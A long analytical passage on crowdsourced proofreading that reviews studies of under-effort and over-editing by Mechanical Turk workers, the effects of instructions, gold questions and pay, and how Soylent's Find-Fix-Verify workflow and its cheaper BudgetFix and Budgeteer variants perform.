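But many of the skips may have been honest. One passage that workers often skipped read, in full, "A lot of coaching ment mentor." Nobody could correct that without guessing what the speaker meant. Some of the confusion may also have come from the transcripts, which the researchers had made by combining the work of two Turkers with the help of speech recognition, a method that got 28% of the words wrong in an earlier test. The skips therefore show that workers avoided difficult passages, but they don't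 show how many of those passages workers could have corrected with more effort.

Caines and colleagues also discarded 249 of the 1,920 corrections (13%) because the workers had done them poorly. That is less than half the rate expected from the 30% rule, but the researchers had not yet rated the fluency of the corrections they kept, so flawed ones could easily have remained. In the Human Macro trials, by contrast, any small flaw counted against a result.

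### Whether heavy editing helped

Counting changes can't distinguish an Eager Beaver from a good editor working on a bad text. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2014) therefore measured how much each editor changed the text and, separately, whether the changes helped. They used an existing collection of 1,792 Urdu sentences that Turkers had translated into English. Three people had translated each sentence, and three native English speakers had edited each translation without seeing the Urdu. A total of 320 editors took part.

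The researchers called the amount of change an editor made "aggressiveness". To measure effectiveness, they compared the text before and after editing with four professional translations of the same sentence. For example, if a 20-word translation needs an average of eight changes to match the professional versions before editing and five afterward, the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.25 changes per word, so the editing helped. If the distance rose instead, the editing would have made the translation worse by this measure.

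Many editors changed little, but some of those who changed a lot brought the translations much closer to professional quality. One translator wrote that the Taliban's pamphlets "had been read in the announcements" in all the mosques. The editor changed this to a single pamphlet "read out on the loudspeakers". The professional translation also has one pamphlet and loudspeakers, so the editor was right, although the change could look like an Eager Beaver's invention. The editor had to guess, because the English text did not mention loudspeakers and the editor could not check the Urdu.

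Other editors made the translations worse. Yan and colleagues divided the editors into five groups by their average effect. The best group improved both good and bad translations, especially the bad ones. The middle group made almost no difference on average, and the two groups below it moved the translations further from the professional versions. If the groups were equal in size, about 40% of the editors made the translations worse on average.

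Yan and colleagues mention Soylent's lazy and overly zealous workers but do not report how many of their own editors were of either kind. An editor in one of the two worst groups may have made many unnecessary changes or just a few bad ones. Some may have done no harm, because the measure also penalizes good edits that are worded differently from the professionals' edits.

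## How instructions, checkable questions and pay change effort

Requesters know little about the workers they hire, but they control the questions, instructions and pay. Researchers have tested changes to all three, nearly always to see whether workers would do more. Experiments on whether workers do too much are very rare, and the closest one is about finding planets rather than editing text.

### Questions that require reading

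In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article and write down what it needed. Experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated the 14 articles used. Nearly half the comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None" or "well written", and one pasted "More pictures to break up the text" under every article they rated.

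The researchers then changed the task so that workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before rating its quality and explaining the rating.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Meaningless, incorrect or copied comments | 102 (48.6%) | 7 (2.5%) |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 64 (30.5%) | 18 (6.5%) |
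| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with the administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues concluded that honest work should take no more effort than a convincing fake. In the first experiment, a worker could cheat within seconds by clicking on some numbers and typing "None". In the second, a cheat had to give counts that the requester could check and keywords that suited the article. This required scrolling through the whole article, and an honest rating then took only a few more seconds, so cheating saved almost no time. Workers could also tell from the questions that someone might check their answers.

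The fall from 102 useless comments to seven is too large to be chance, but it may be due as much to who took part as to how hard they tried. In the first experiment, the researchers flagged 123 ratings as suspicious because of the comment or the speed, and just eight workers had submitted 90 of them. If those eight stayed away the second time, the results would have improved whatever the questions were. The two counts also cover answers to different questions, and "None" may sometimes be an honest answer when the question is what an article needs. PARC's *How to reduce the cost of doing user studies with Crowdsourcing* (2008), a blog post from the laboratory where the researchers worked, put the share of honest ratings in the first experiment at about 41%, which assumes that every flagged rating was dishonest. The closer match with the administrators could easily be chance, since it rests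 on only 14 articles.

A requester could apply the same principle to proofreading by asking workers to state the paragraph's main point in a few words or copy out its worst sentence. The worker who corrected only "comradeship" would have had to read the rest of the essay. An Eager Beaver has usually read the text already, so these questions would not stop them from making unnecessary changes.

Asking workers to give a reason for every change might make them more selective. Ben, the imaginary worker who made eight changes at half a cent each, would stop at three if writing a reason raised the cost of each change to 2 cents. But real mistakes would also take more work to correct, so the author might get fewer unnecessary changes and more missed errors. Soylent's proofreader did show authors an explanation of each problem, but its designers don't report whether this made workers more selective.

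### What "at least one" asks for

Soylent's instructions for shortening a paragraph began with a request to "identify at least one area that can be shortened" without changing the meaning. This requires workers to mark something but doesn't limit how much they mark. A worker who marks only one of six wordy phrases satisfies the instruction, as does a worker who marks every sentence.

Bernstein and colleagues next instructed the workers who rewrote a marked passage to shorten it while keeping its meaning. They didn't specify how much to cut, so deleting one "very" would be enough. To limit excess, their software displayed the whole paragraph but let workers edit only the sentences containing the marked passage, so they could not reformat the rest of the page.

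Workers who judged the rewrites were asked to flag at least one with significant style errors and at least one that significantly changed the meaning. If all the rewrites are good, a worker who follows these instructions has to flag a good one. A minimum meant for Lazy Turkers can therefore make careful workers commit errors, and good rewrites are kept only if the judges flag different ones. The same would happen if a requester asked for at least three corrections to a paragraph with one mistake.

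Setting a minimum requirement can also lower effort. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 common spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words and offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to list the mistakes with their line numbers and correct spellings. They told a random half of the workers that finding at least one typo would guarantee payment. This requirement was easy to meet because the first typo always came before the third line. Among workers not offered a bonus, those given the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average than those without it.

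This is good evidence that fear of rejection makes people work harder, as the signalling explanation predicts. Workers learned from the guarantee how little they needed to do, and some did less.

In a follow-up experiment, the form of a target affected how many typos workers found. Ho and colleagues offered some workers a $1 bonus for finding at least five typos, and others the same bonus for finding at least 25% of the typos that other workers had found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were practically the same, but the 25% group found 1.9 more on average. The five-typo group found about 0.8 fewer than workers who were offered no bonus, though the locations of the typos they found suggest that they did not stop reading any earlier. The researchers suggest that the 25% group may have found more because they did not know how many typos there were and thought they needed more than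 five.

A vague target may therefore get more work out of a Lazy Turker, who has to do extra to be safe. It could also encourage an Eager Beaver to make too many changes for the same reason. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers counted only real typos. A worker who listed all 20 typos along with 50 correctly spelled words would have got a perfect score.

The best evidence that instructions can make editors change less comes from Sakaguchi and colleagues' study of student essays. Crowd workers made less than a third as many changes when asked for minimal edits as when asked for fluency edits. This effect was much larger than that of any minimum set for the workers looking for typos, though the two instructions also asked for different kinds of editing.

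A requester could set both a minimum and a maximum, as Kittur and colleagues did when they asked for four to six keywords. Asking for one to three marked phrases would stop an Eager Beaver from marking everything. But the requester can't know whether three is enough without reading the text closely, and after doing that would hardly need the worker.

### Visible gold

Proofreading is a variable-effort task, to use the term from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021). A paragraph may have one mistake or twenty, and nobody knows how many until someone has looked. Workers decide for themselves when to stop.

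The researchers studied this with photographs instead of text. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in 140 images, each with one to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. They averaged the scores over all the real faces, counting missed faces as zero. The average was 73.7 out of 100, and it fell as the number of faces rose.

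They then mixed in gold questions, which are images with known answers. Requesters usually keep these secret, but here workers saw the answer immediately after submitting each one. The screen showed the correct boxes beside the worker's own, along with the number of faces missed and the number of boxes that matched no face. With one gold image for every four ordinary ones, the average rose to 75.5.

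In a stronger version, workers saw more gold images at the start and fewer later, and a banner displayed their running score. High scores earned a bonus, and repeated failures led to exclusion. The average reached 79.3, and most of the improvement came on images with many faces, where a worker saves the most work by stopping early. Workers spent slightly less time per image than those who got no feedback. Because the researchers introduced the banner, the bonuses and the threat of exclusion together, it is unclear which helped most.

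All this concerns workers doing too little. Workers were told about boxes they should not have drawn, but those boxes did not lower their score. Someone who boxed all ten faces in a photograph perfectly and then drew 20 more boxes around lamps and dogs would get 100, while someone who drew one perfect box and stopped would get 10.

A requester could plant mistakes in some of the paragraphs to be edited, then show workers the mistakes they missed. To restrain Eager Beavers, the requester could also include paragraphs that need no changes and point out every change a worker made to them. This would be easiest for spelling and grammar. If the task were to improve style, a worker could fairly object that a paragraph meant to need no changes had room for improvement.

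### Telling workers what the work is for

Workers on Mechanical Turk often did not know why anyone wanted their work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested whether this mattered by hiring 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents.

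The researchers told one random group that they were helping scientists to identify tumour cells, and thanked them. A second group learned only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same description and a warning that their work would be thrown away.

| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |

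Workers who knew the purpose were also about 23% more likely to mark at least five images, but they were not clearly more accurate. Workers found 91% of the cells on average, and those who expected the researchers to discard their work found about 7% fewer. Chandler and Kapelner may have underestimated this effect, because the workers who most minded having their work discarded had probably left before marking anything.

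An author who tells workers that a paragraph is part of a job application may get it back sooner, but not necessarily with fewer mistakes. Workers who suspect that nobody will read their edits are likely to be less careful. Both findings are mainly about Lazy Turkers.

It is unclear whether a good cause would also produce more Eager Beavers. In this experiment, people who wanted to help could mark another image, as the researchers wanted. A proofreader with a single paragraph has fewer ways to help, and one of them is to change more of it.

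Encouragement can also fail. In the large online experiment reported in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, workers who were told beforehand that they were expected to do well produced about 5% less than those who were not, with no difference in quality. Specific goals had no significant effect on output or quality.

### Higher pay and bonuses

An experiment by Mason and Watts (2009) suggested that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. Workers put shuffled pictures from a traffic camera back in order, which is hard when the traffic is slow. Those on higher pay did more of this but were no more accurate, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's report of a talk by Duncan Watts. Mason and Watts suspected that people judge a fair wage by the wage on offer, so workers on higher pay do not feel better paid.

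Ho and colleagues got a different result for proofreading. They promised some workers an extra dollar no matter how many typos they found, and offered others the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both groups found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. Because only about 47% of the workers offered the conditional bonus earned it, it cost about 36 cents for each extra typo, compared with 77 cents for the guaranteed bonus.

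The bonus payments also help readers judge the size of the guaranteed-pay effect described earlier. If the workers between them found all 20 typos, each worker who earned the bonus must have found at least 15. Given the reported differences between groups, even workers who knew that one typo was enough must then have found at least four on average, so few of them can have been Lazy Turkers in the strictest sense.

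Higher pay improved proofreading but not the sorting of traffic pictures. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier studies either had easy tasks or had a clear idea of what was good enough. The proofreaders had to guess what was good enough, and higher pay gave them more to lose if they guessed too low. In the model with Ana and Ben, higher pay has the same effect as a harsher penalty for rejection, so only Ben makes more changes. An author who pays more may therefore get more real corrections from some workers and more unnecessary changes from others.

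The size of the bonus matters to some extent. In the typo experiment, adding 5 cents to a base of 50 made no difference, but each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But their smallest bonus was 4 cents on a base of 1 cent, so it may already have been large enough to get workers' attention. When the bonus changed between two similar tasks, workers did better if it went up and worse if it went down.

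Higher pay can improve work only if more effort would improve it. Workers looking for typos found 0.42 more on average for each extra minute they spent, so the gain of 1.3 typos corresponds to about three minutes of reading. When Ho and colleagues had workers transcribe recordings of people with heavy accents, those who took longer did no better, and bonuses didn't help. Average accuracy was only about 75%, so there was room to improve, but the workers probably couldn't make out the words.

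### Would paying for each correction encourage unneeded ones?

If the requester paid for every change without checking it, workers would almost certainly make needless edits. At 2 cents a change, a worker who spends half a cent's worth of time replacing "big" with "large" makes a profit of 1.5 cents, and any page has room for dozens of such swaps.

Checking helps less than one might expect. Suppose the requester pays *b* for each change they accept and deducts *d* for each one they reject. If a change costs the worker *c* in time and has a chance *q* of being accepted, it is worth making when

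*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *d* > *c*

If an accepted change pays 2 cents, each change costs the worker half a cent to make, and there is no deduction for rejected changes, the worker should make any change that has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A deduction of 2 cents raises this threshold to 62.5%. But a harmless synonym might get past a busy requester 90% of the time. The deduction would have to be more than 13 cents to make it unprofitable, over six times the pay for an accepted change. Few workers would then risk correcting a mistake they were unsure about.

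The planet study, *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), is the closest test of this. Workers on Mechanical Turk marked any dip in graphs of stars' brightness that a passing planet might have caused. The researchers paid some workers per graph, some for their time and some for each dip they marked, whether or not it was real. They measured both precision and recall. Of the 1,000 graphs, 750 contained no known planet, so the right answer was usually to mark nothing. Editing experiments, by contrast, rarely include text that needs no changes.

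Mao and colleagues allowed at most eight marks on a graph, because workers paid per mark could otherwise have kept adding false ones. They also made workers spend at least five seconds on each graph, so that those on a fixed price could not just click through. The three payment schemes cost about the same overall but led to significant differences in quality and in the time workers spent. Proofreaders paid per correction would face the same temptation as planet hunters paid per mark, and probably have more opportunities, since a sentence can be changed in far more ways than a graph can be marked.

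Paying only for correct answers removes that temptation, but it can cause other problems. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested it on a task where workers drew boxes around faces, offering a small fixed fee and a bonus of 4 cents for each correct box after the first. The average score dropped from 73.7 under ordinary payment to 59.5. The researchers think workers were reluctant to do extra work for a bonus they might not get. Setting the price in advance based on the number of faces led to an average of 69.1, still below ordinary payment. It also requires the requester to know how many faces there are.

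Another option is to pay workers for agreeing with each other. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how other workers would answer the same questions. An editor paid this way would have little reason to write ten synonyms for "dominant", because nobody else is likely to write the same ten. This might be the only payment scheme here that discourages both doing too little and doing too much. But good editors so rarely make identical edits that paying for exact agreement would penalise nearly everyone.

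### Does effort depend on the worker or the task?

Requesters should look for better workers if some people are just lazy, but redesign the task if it makes people lazy. Eight people gave most of the suspicious Wikipedia ratings, which suggests that some workers are the problem. The typo experiments suggest that the task also affects effort, because random groups of people did more work or less depending on what the researchers promised them.

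Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, provide the strongest evidence that effort depends on the worker. They followed Mechanical Turk workers who wrote descriptions of images for up to nine months. Those who did at least 100 of these tasks began with an average accuracy of 97.9% and ended with 96.6%. About 7% of them satisficed by writing much the same phrases for almost every image. The phrases were correct, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this.

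To find out whether workers were aiming for the minimum, the researchers gave 1,134 people batches of yes-or-no questions about whether a description fitted an image. Each batch included three test questions. Half of the workers risked rejection if they got less than 96% of their recent test questions right, and the other half if they got less than 70%. Only some workers could see their score and the threshold.

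The threshold made no significant difference to accuracy, which averaged between 93% and 95% in all four groups, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% threshold, 200 stopped after falling below it. A requester who looked only at the remaining workers might have thought the strict threshold had made people more careful.

This seems to contradict the finding that typo hunters did less when they knew that one typo was enough, but the two tasks offer different ways of saving effort. A typo hunter can stop early and still submit something that looks finished, while someone with a list of yes-or-no questions has to answer them all and can save effort only by being careless. The test questions were also very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers could get these right with little effort, so Hata and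 colleagues had little chance of detecting any extra effort.

The type of task also seems to affect how many people cheat. Eickhoff and de Vries judged 38% of submissions dishonest when workers rated web pages for relevance to a search, but only 2% when workers decided whether pages were suitable for children and answered a survey. Requiring a past approval rate of 99% instead of 95% hardly changed cheating on the relevance task. Mixing up the pages and searches, which made it harder for workers to repeat the same answer, cut cheating from 29% to about 17%. Because workers choose their tasks, though, the cheats may have moved to other tasks instead of becoming honest.

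Most plausibly, people bring a fairly steady level of care to a particular task, while the task determines how much they can leave out unnoticed. They can leave out a lot when editing, so task design probably matters more for editing than it did for the yes-or-no questions.

Choosing workers carefully is still worthwhile. Hata and colleagues could predict a worker's accuracy at the end of a long job from their first five tasks, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that every worker was average gave an error of 6.9 points. A requester could try out editors in the same way, but would have to count unneeded changes as well as missed mistakes, because an Eager Beaver might correct every mistake and also rewrite everything around it.

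## How separate find, fix and verify stages limit both behaviours

Even with better instructions and better workers, one person can still edit the whole paragraph. Soylent prevents this with Find-Fix-Verify, the workflow behind both Shortn and Crowdproof. One group of workers marks patches of text that need a change, a second group rewrites them, and a third votes on the rewrites. Bernstein and colleagues intended these stages to stop any one worker from doing too much, doing too little or adding new errors.

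### One paragraph through Shortn

A diagram in the 2015 version shows Shortn processing a paragraph about Soylent. The paragraph begins "Soylent is a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface. It focuses on three main tasks" and then lists the tasks.

In the Find stage, the software shows ten workers the paragraph and asks each to mark at least one passage that could be shorter. They can't change anything yet. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of the workers marked. Here the selected passage evidently spans the first two sentences, because a later worker joins them.

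An Eager Beaver who marks every sentence has no effect at the find stage unless someone else marks the same places. A Lazy Turker who marks the first wordy phrase and leaves also does little harm, as long as two of the other nine workers read to the end.

In the Fix stage, five workers see the whole paragraph with the patch highlighted, but they can edit only the text around it. Each writes a shorter version and says whether the patch could be cut entirely. One rewrite in the diagram turns the two sentences into "Soylent, a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface, focuses on three tasks", which saves three words. Another introduces a grammatical error, beginning "Soylent is a prototypes".

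Bernstein and colleagues argue that a separate fix stage matters most for Lazy Turkers, who would pick the easiest error if they had to find one as well as fix it. Ten lazy proofreaders working on the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph might all correct "comradeship" and leave "is must be present" alone. If the software gives them "is must be present" as their patch, they have to do something about it. An Eager Beaver can't edit anything outside the patch. Within it, a Lazy Turker can still make a token cut, and an Eager Beaver can still offer ten synonyms for "dominant".

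In the Verify stage, the software removes duplicate rewrites, shuffles the rest and shows them to five new workers, with changes in colour and deletions crossed out. These workers flag rewrites that have bad style or change the meaning, and the software removes any that a majority flags. Nobody who wrote a rewrite for the paragraph may vote on it. Crowdproof's voters instead choose the best correction, because the menu needs a default. Voting can keep some lazy or overeager edits out of the author's document, but it doesn't make workers try harder or show more restraint.

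Shortn aims for ten finders, five fixers and five voters. To avoid waiting indefinitely, it moves on from a stage after 15 minutes if it has at least six finders, three fixers or three voters, respectively.

### How many finders have to agree

With ten finders, the 20% rule means that two of them have to mark the same passage. If each marks it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it survives is

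1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)⁹

The two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody marks it and that exactly one person does. The table compares Soylent's rule with two stricter ones.

| Chance that each finder marks the passage | Two of ten must agree | Three of ten | Five of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 85% | 62% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 62% |

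An error that three in ten workers would notice has a good chance of reaching the Fix stage, but one that only a specialist would notice will probably stay in the text.

The same calculation applies to unnecessary marks. If one worker in ten is an Eager Beaver who marks everything, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the ten finders will do this, which is enough to send the whole paragraph to the fix stage. Requiring three marks would cut this chance to 7%, but would also miss many more real errors. A low threshold is better if later workers can reject bad changes but can't correct errors that the finders missed.

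In Soylent's tests, the Find stage was weaker than these figures suggest. The team spent an average of 55 cents per paragraph on marks that cost 8 cents each, so each paragraph had about seven finders. With seven finders, two of whom still had to agree, the 85% in the table falls to 67% and the 8.6% to 4.4%.

The assumption that finders choose errors independently is also doubtful. Bernstein and colleagues suspected that Lazy Turkers prefer errors near the beginning of a paragraph, and a browser underlines the same misspelling for everyone, so ten lazy finders could easily all mark the same word. Separating Find from Fix stops a lazy fixer from choosing the easiest error, but a lazy finder can still choose it.

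The Find stage can succeed even when most workers do too little, because it needs only two thorough ones. Suppose that three in ten workers mark every error and the rest mark only the most obvious one. The chance of getting at least two thorough workers among ten is again 85%. But the less obvious errors are now kept or dropped together, so about one paragraph in seven would go on to the next stage with only its most obvious error marked.

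### The chance of a good rewrite

The designers reasoned that three to five fixers would be enough even if 30% of the work was bad. If three fixers fail independently, the chance that all of them write something bad is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the chance of at least one good rewrite is 97.3%. With five fixers, it is 99.8%. Even at the 45% rate of ungrammatical suggestions seen in Crowdproof, five fixers would produce at least one good rewrite 98% of the time.

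Failures are not always independent, however. More fixers would not have corrected "GUI" if none of them knew the term.

Suppose instead that one patch in ten is beyond every available worker, and that each worker fails on 22% of the rest. The average failure rate is still about 30%, but five fixers now produce a good rewrite for only about 90% of patches, and fifty would do no better. The requester would need a different kind of worker for the remaining tenth.

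A good rewrite is also useful only if the voters keep it.

### What the voters removed

Shortn's voters removed 19 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites, along with 15 grammatical ones.

| | Before voting | Removed | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | 37 | 19 | 18 |
| Grammatical | 89 | 15 | 74 |
| Total | 126 | 34 | 92 |
| Share ungrammatical | 29% | 56% | 20% |

Removing 34 rewrites at random would have caught about ten of the bad ones, so the voters did better than chance. But one in five of the surviving rewrites was still ungrammatical. The voters made 33 wrong decisions by this measure, or about 26%. (The paper prints the division as 33 by 137, which would be 24%, but its stated result of 26.1% fits its own count of 126.)

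Bernstein and colleagues believed that workers are better at judging suggestions than at writing them. For Shortn, the difference was small, since writers produced bad grammar 29% of the time and voters misjudged it 26% of the time. If five people judged each rewrite independently, a single voter must have flagged an ungrammatical rewrite only about 51% of the time. Because each voter was right only about half the time, adding more would have helped little. On the same assumptions, 25 voters would have removed only about 53% of the bad rewrites.

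This result may understate the voters' accuracy. The team judged the rewrites only on grammar, but voters also had to flag rewrites that changed the meaning, so they may have been right to reject some of the 15 grammatical ones. They may have rejected others because they were told to flag at least one rewrite for each kind of fault.

Microsoft Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites at no extra cost. Together, Word and the voters caught 24. Software could therefore do part of the voters' work of checking grammar, but in 2010 it could not check whether a shortened sentence kept its meaning.

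Voting worked better in Crowdproof. Although 28 of the 62 different suggestions (45%) were ungrammatical, the winning suggestions fixed 29 of the 33 errors in the patches. Choosing the best of several corrections is easier than flagging all the bad ones, because a voter who recognises one good correction can ignore the rest.

It is unclear whether Crowdproof needed voters. Correct answers are often identical, so the software might have done nearly as well by choosing the correction most fixers wrote. The team reports no test of this cheaper method.

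### Errors that nobody marked

Before running Crowdproof, the team labelled every spelling, grammar and style error they could find in five short texts. They counted an error as caught if it was inside a patch, even if the finders had marked that patch for another reason.

| Text | Errors | Caught | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled passage that Word's checker had accepted | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Essay by a student writing in a second language | 12 | 5 | 4 |
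| Notes from a presentation | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Poorly written Wikipedia article | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Draft research paper | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 33 | 29 |

Of the 20 errors left in the final texts, 16 had never been in a patch. The other four were the less obvious errors that fixers had left in patches. Voters can only choose from the list, so a voter who noticed one of these errors could do nothing about it if no fixer had corrected it.

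Find-Fix-Verify is better at preventing bad changes than missed errors. A bad change gets into the document only if two finders mark the passage, a fixer writes the change and the voters let it through. But if the finders overlook an error, nobody in the later stages has the job of looking for it.

An author who judged Crowdproof by the edits it returned could easily overlook this, because each correction would come with an explanation and several people's approval, while the 16 missed errors would be unmarked, like the correct text around them. The student in the table would have seen five problems marked and might reasonably have concluded that the rest of the essay was fine, although seven errors remained.

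The extra checks on changes don't help when workers share the same mistaken view. Finders, fixers and voters must all have objected to the triple dashes that one author liked. Bernstein and colleagues also don't report how many of Crowdproof's patches contained no error, so its precision is unknown, which leaves much about Eager Beavers unknown too.

Word's grammar checker helped more with missed errors than with bad rewrites. It found only 15 of the 49 errors, but the crowd had missed seven of those, so together they found 40. Running a checker first would be cheap, and the crowd could then concentrate on the errors the checker missed.

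More finders would help too, though not by much for errors that few people notice. If 5% of workers notice an error, it would get the required two marks 26% of the time with 20 finders, up from 8.6% with 10. The extra finders would also make more unneeded marks.

Another option is to repeat the whole process, as the team did when they put Shortn's shortest version of the blog post through Shortn again. Each pass cut the text to between 70% and 80% of its previous length, and after three passes it was less than half as long as the original, with little loss of readability or content. Each pass gives new finders a chance to notice what the last group missed, but in proofreading they could also change things that were already right.

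### The price of splitting the work

Shortn cost $1.41 per paragraph: 55 cents to find an average of two patches, 48 cents to rewrite them and 38 cents to vote on the rewrites. Across all 24 test paragraphs, voting cost about $9 and removed 19 ungrammatical rewrites, or about 48 cents for each one removed. Crowdproof cost more, an average of $3.40 per paragraph, because the team chose texts full of errors and each patch needs its own fixers and voters. The five texts cost $17.22 in total, or about 59 cents per error fixed.

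Checking can cost even more when the voters have to look something up. In *Crowdsourcing County-Level Data on Early COVID-19 Policy Interventions in the United States* (2021), researchers who had paid Turkers to collect the dates of local policies considered paying others to verify the dates. Giving verifiers a checklist of common mistakes did not work much better than asking them whether the date appeared in the sources. Reducing the error meaningfully took five verifiers per county at $18.40 each, or $92 per county. The researchers decided to combine the original answers instead.

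Splitting the work also takes time, because no one can rewrite a patch until the finders have finished, and no one can vote until the rewrites are in. Most of Shortn's test paragraphs took between 44 and 84 minutes, but those from a highly technical text took from just over two hours to more than eight. The designers thought that paying 1 cent per task would cut the cost to 30 cents a paragraph without lowering quality, but would slow the later stages.

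Dividing the work causes some errors. The two mismatched halves of the technical sentence described earlier came from separate patches, so neither worker could know what the other was cutting. Voters could not catch the mismatch because they judged the rewrites for each patch separately. If a paragraph has two patches, each with five rewrites and the original, the slider can combine them in 36 ways, and nobody has read most of those combinations. Kittur notes this limitation when introducing the 2015 version, saying that changes to large areas, or to separate areas that depend on each other, can harm quality.

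Complete deletions caused a similar problem. Fixers could vote to remove a patch but could not edit the text around it, so deletions often left a capital letter or punctuation mark in the wrong place, which an ordinary editor would have corrected.

The restrictions that restrain an Eager Beaver also limit a good editor. In the 2015 version, Bernstein and colleagues concede that Find-Fix-Verify makes large changes difficult for particularly skilled workers and may frustrate experts. For example, if a paragraph is hard to follow because its conclusion comes first, a skilled editor would move one sentence, but a fixer who can edit only one patch can't do that. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) later examined more broadly how crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work.

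### Cheaper versions of the same stages

In *BudgetFix*, Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) tested whether the three stages needed so many workers. They took 97 sentences from children's stories, computer science textbooks and research papers, and put one mistake in each, either an extra letter, a missing letter or a grammatical error. Their re-run of Soylent's workflow corrected 86 of the sentences (89%) at an average cost of $1.40.

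This is much better than Crowdproof's 29 out of 49, probably in part because each worker had only one sentence to read and one mistake to find. But the test is weak evidence about Lazy Turkers, because a worker can't pick the easiest error and ignore the others if there is only one.

The BudgetFix algorithm spends less by dropping weak candidates early. It compares how many finders marked each passage and sends to the Fix stage only those whose share is within a set margin of the most popular one. Fixers can answer that a passage needs no change, so they can reject an Eager Beaver's mark without inventing an edit. The algorithm gradually eliminates the passages that fewest people want to fix. Bernstein and colleagues don't mention a no-change option in their Fix stage.

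One version of BudgetFix found as many correct answers as Soylent's workflow and cost $1.08 per sentence. Both used ten finders, but BudgetFix needed an average of 4.2 fixes instead of 6.1, and 3.6 votes instead of 7.6. Tran-Thanh and colleagues tried 163 combinations of settings. For 124 of them, accuracy was not significantly different from Soylent's and the cost was 32% lower on average, though some of these corrected seven fewer sentences. Combinations with exactly the same accuracy as Soylent cost 16% less on average. The other 39 combinations were significantly less accurate because they used too few finders or fixers, typically two to four.

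The algorithm also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If *N* workers look for the mistake and the margin is *ε*, the real mistake reaches the Fix stage with a probability of at least

1 − 2 × exp(−*N* × *ε*² / 2)

For the $1.08 version, which had ten finders and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.9 on the probability. A probability can't be below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee with the same margin would take about 738 finders. The formula describes a worst case. The algorithm did far better in the experiment, and that result, rather than the theorem, is the evidence that it works.

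The theorem also assumes that workers give their honest best guess and mark the real mistake more often than any other passage. In a paragraph with several mistakes, workers would often mark the easiest one most. If eight of ten finders marked "comradeship" and four marked "is must be present", Soylent would send both to the fix stage. BudgetFix with a margin of 0.1 would drop the second, so a rule that saves money on sentences with one mistake could leave more mistakes uncorrected in ordinary text. Tran-Thanh and colleagues left texts with several mistakes to future work, along with a version that could return to an earlier stage after detecting a problem.

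In *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (2015), the same team tried a second algorithm, Budgeteer, which spends more on difficult sentences. It begins with three finders for each sentence. If they all mark the same place, it collects three fixes, and if those agree, it collects three votes. It spends the remaining money on sentences where the workers disagree. The team tested it on 100 sentences, including some from the terms and conditions of online shops.

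| Method | Cost per sentence | Sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent's workflow | $1.38 | 84.4% |
| BudgetFix, with the best settings | $0.71 | 85.1% |
| Budgeteer | $0.75 | 85.3% |

Soylent's workflow wasted about half the money spent on these sentences. Budgeteer needed only a total budget as input. BudgetFix was slightly cheaper, but the researchers had chosen its settings by hand, and a small change to them could lower its accuracy to 73%.

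Spending more money brought less and less improvement, partly because several sentences had errors that no worker corrected. Those cases are direct evidence against the assumption that fixers fail independently. If many workers each had an independent 70% chance of correcting any given sentence, they would be very unlikely to all fail on the same one.

### Would one stage do as well?

Soylent's designers never compared Find-Fix-Verify with a version in which each worker edited a whole paragraph. Neither did Tran-Thanh and colleagues, whose three methods all use the same stages. The best evidence for any single stage is the comparison before and after voting in Shortn, which shows that voters removed some bad rewrites. No similar comparison tests the separation of Find from Fix, which was supposed to control Lazy Turkers.

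A fair test would have to spend the same amount on each method. The $1.41 that Shortn cost per paragraph would pay one editor for nearly 12 minutes at the US federal minimum wage, which is plenty of time to read 100 words several times. It would also pay a dozen people 8 cents each to edit the whole paragraph and still leave enough to pay others to vote on the results. Researchers would need to count both the errors left in and the unneeded changes made, because a method could do better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

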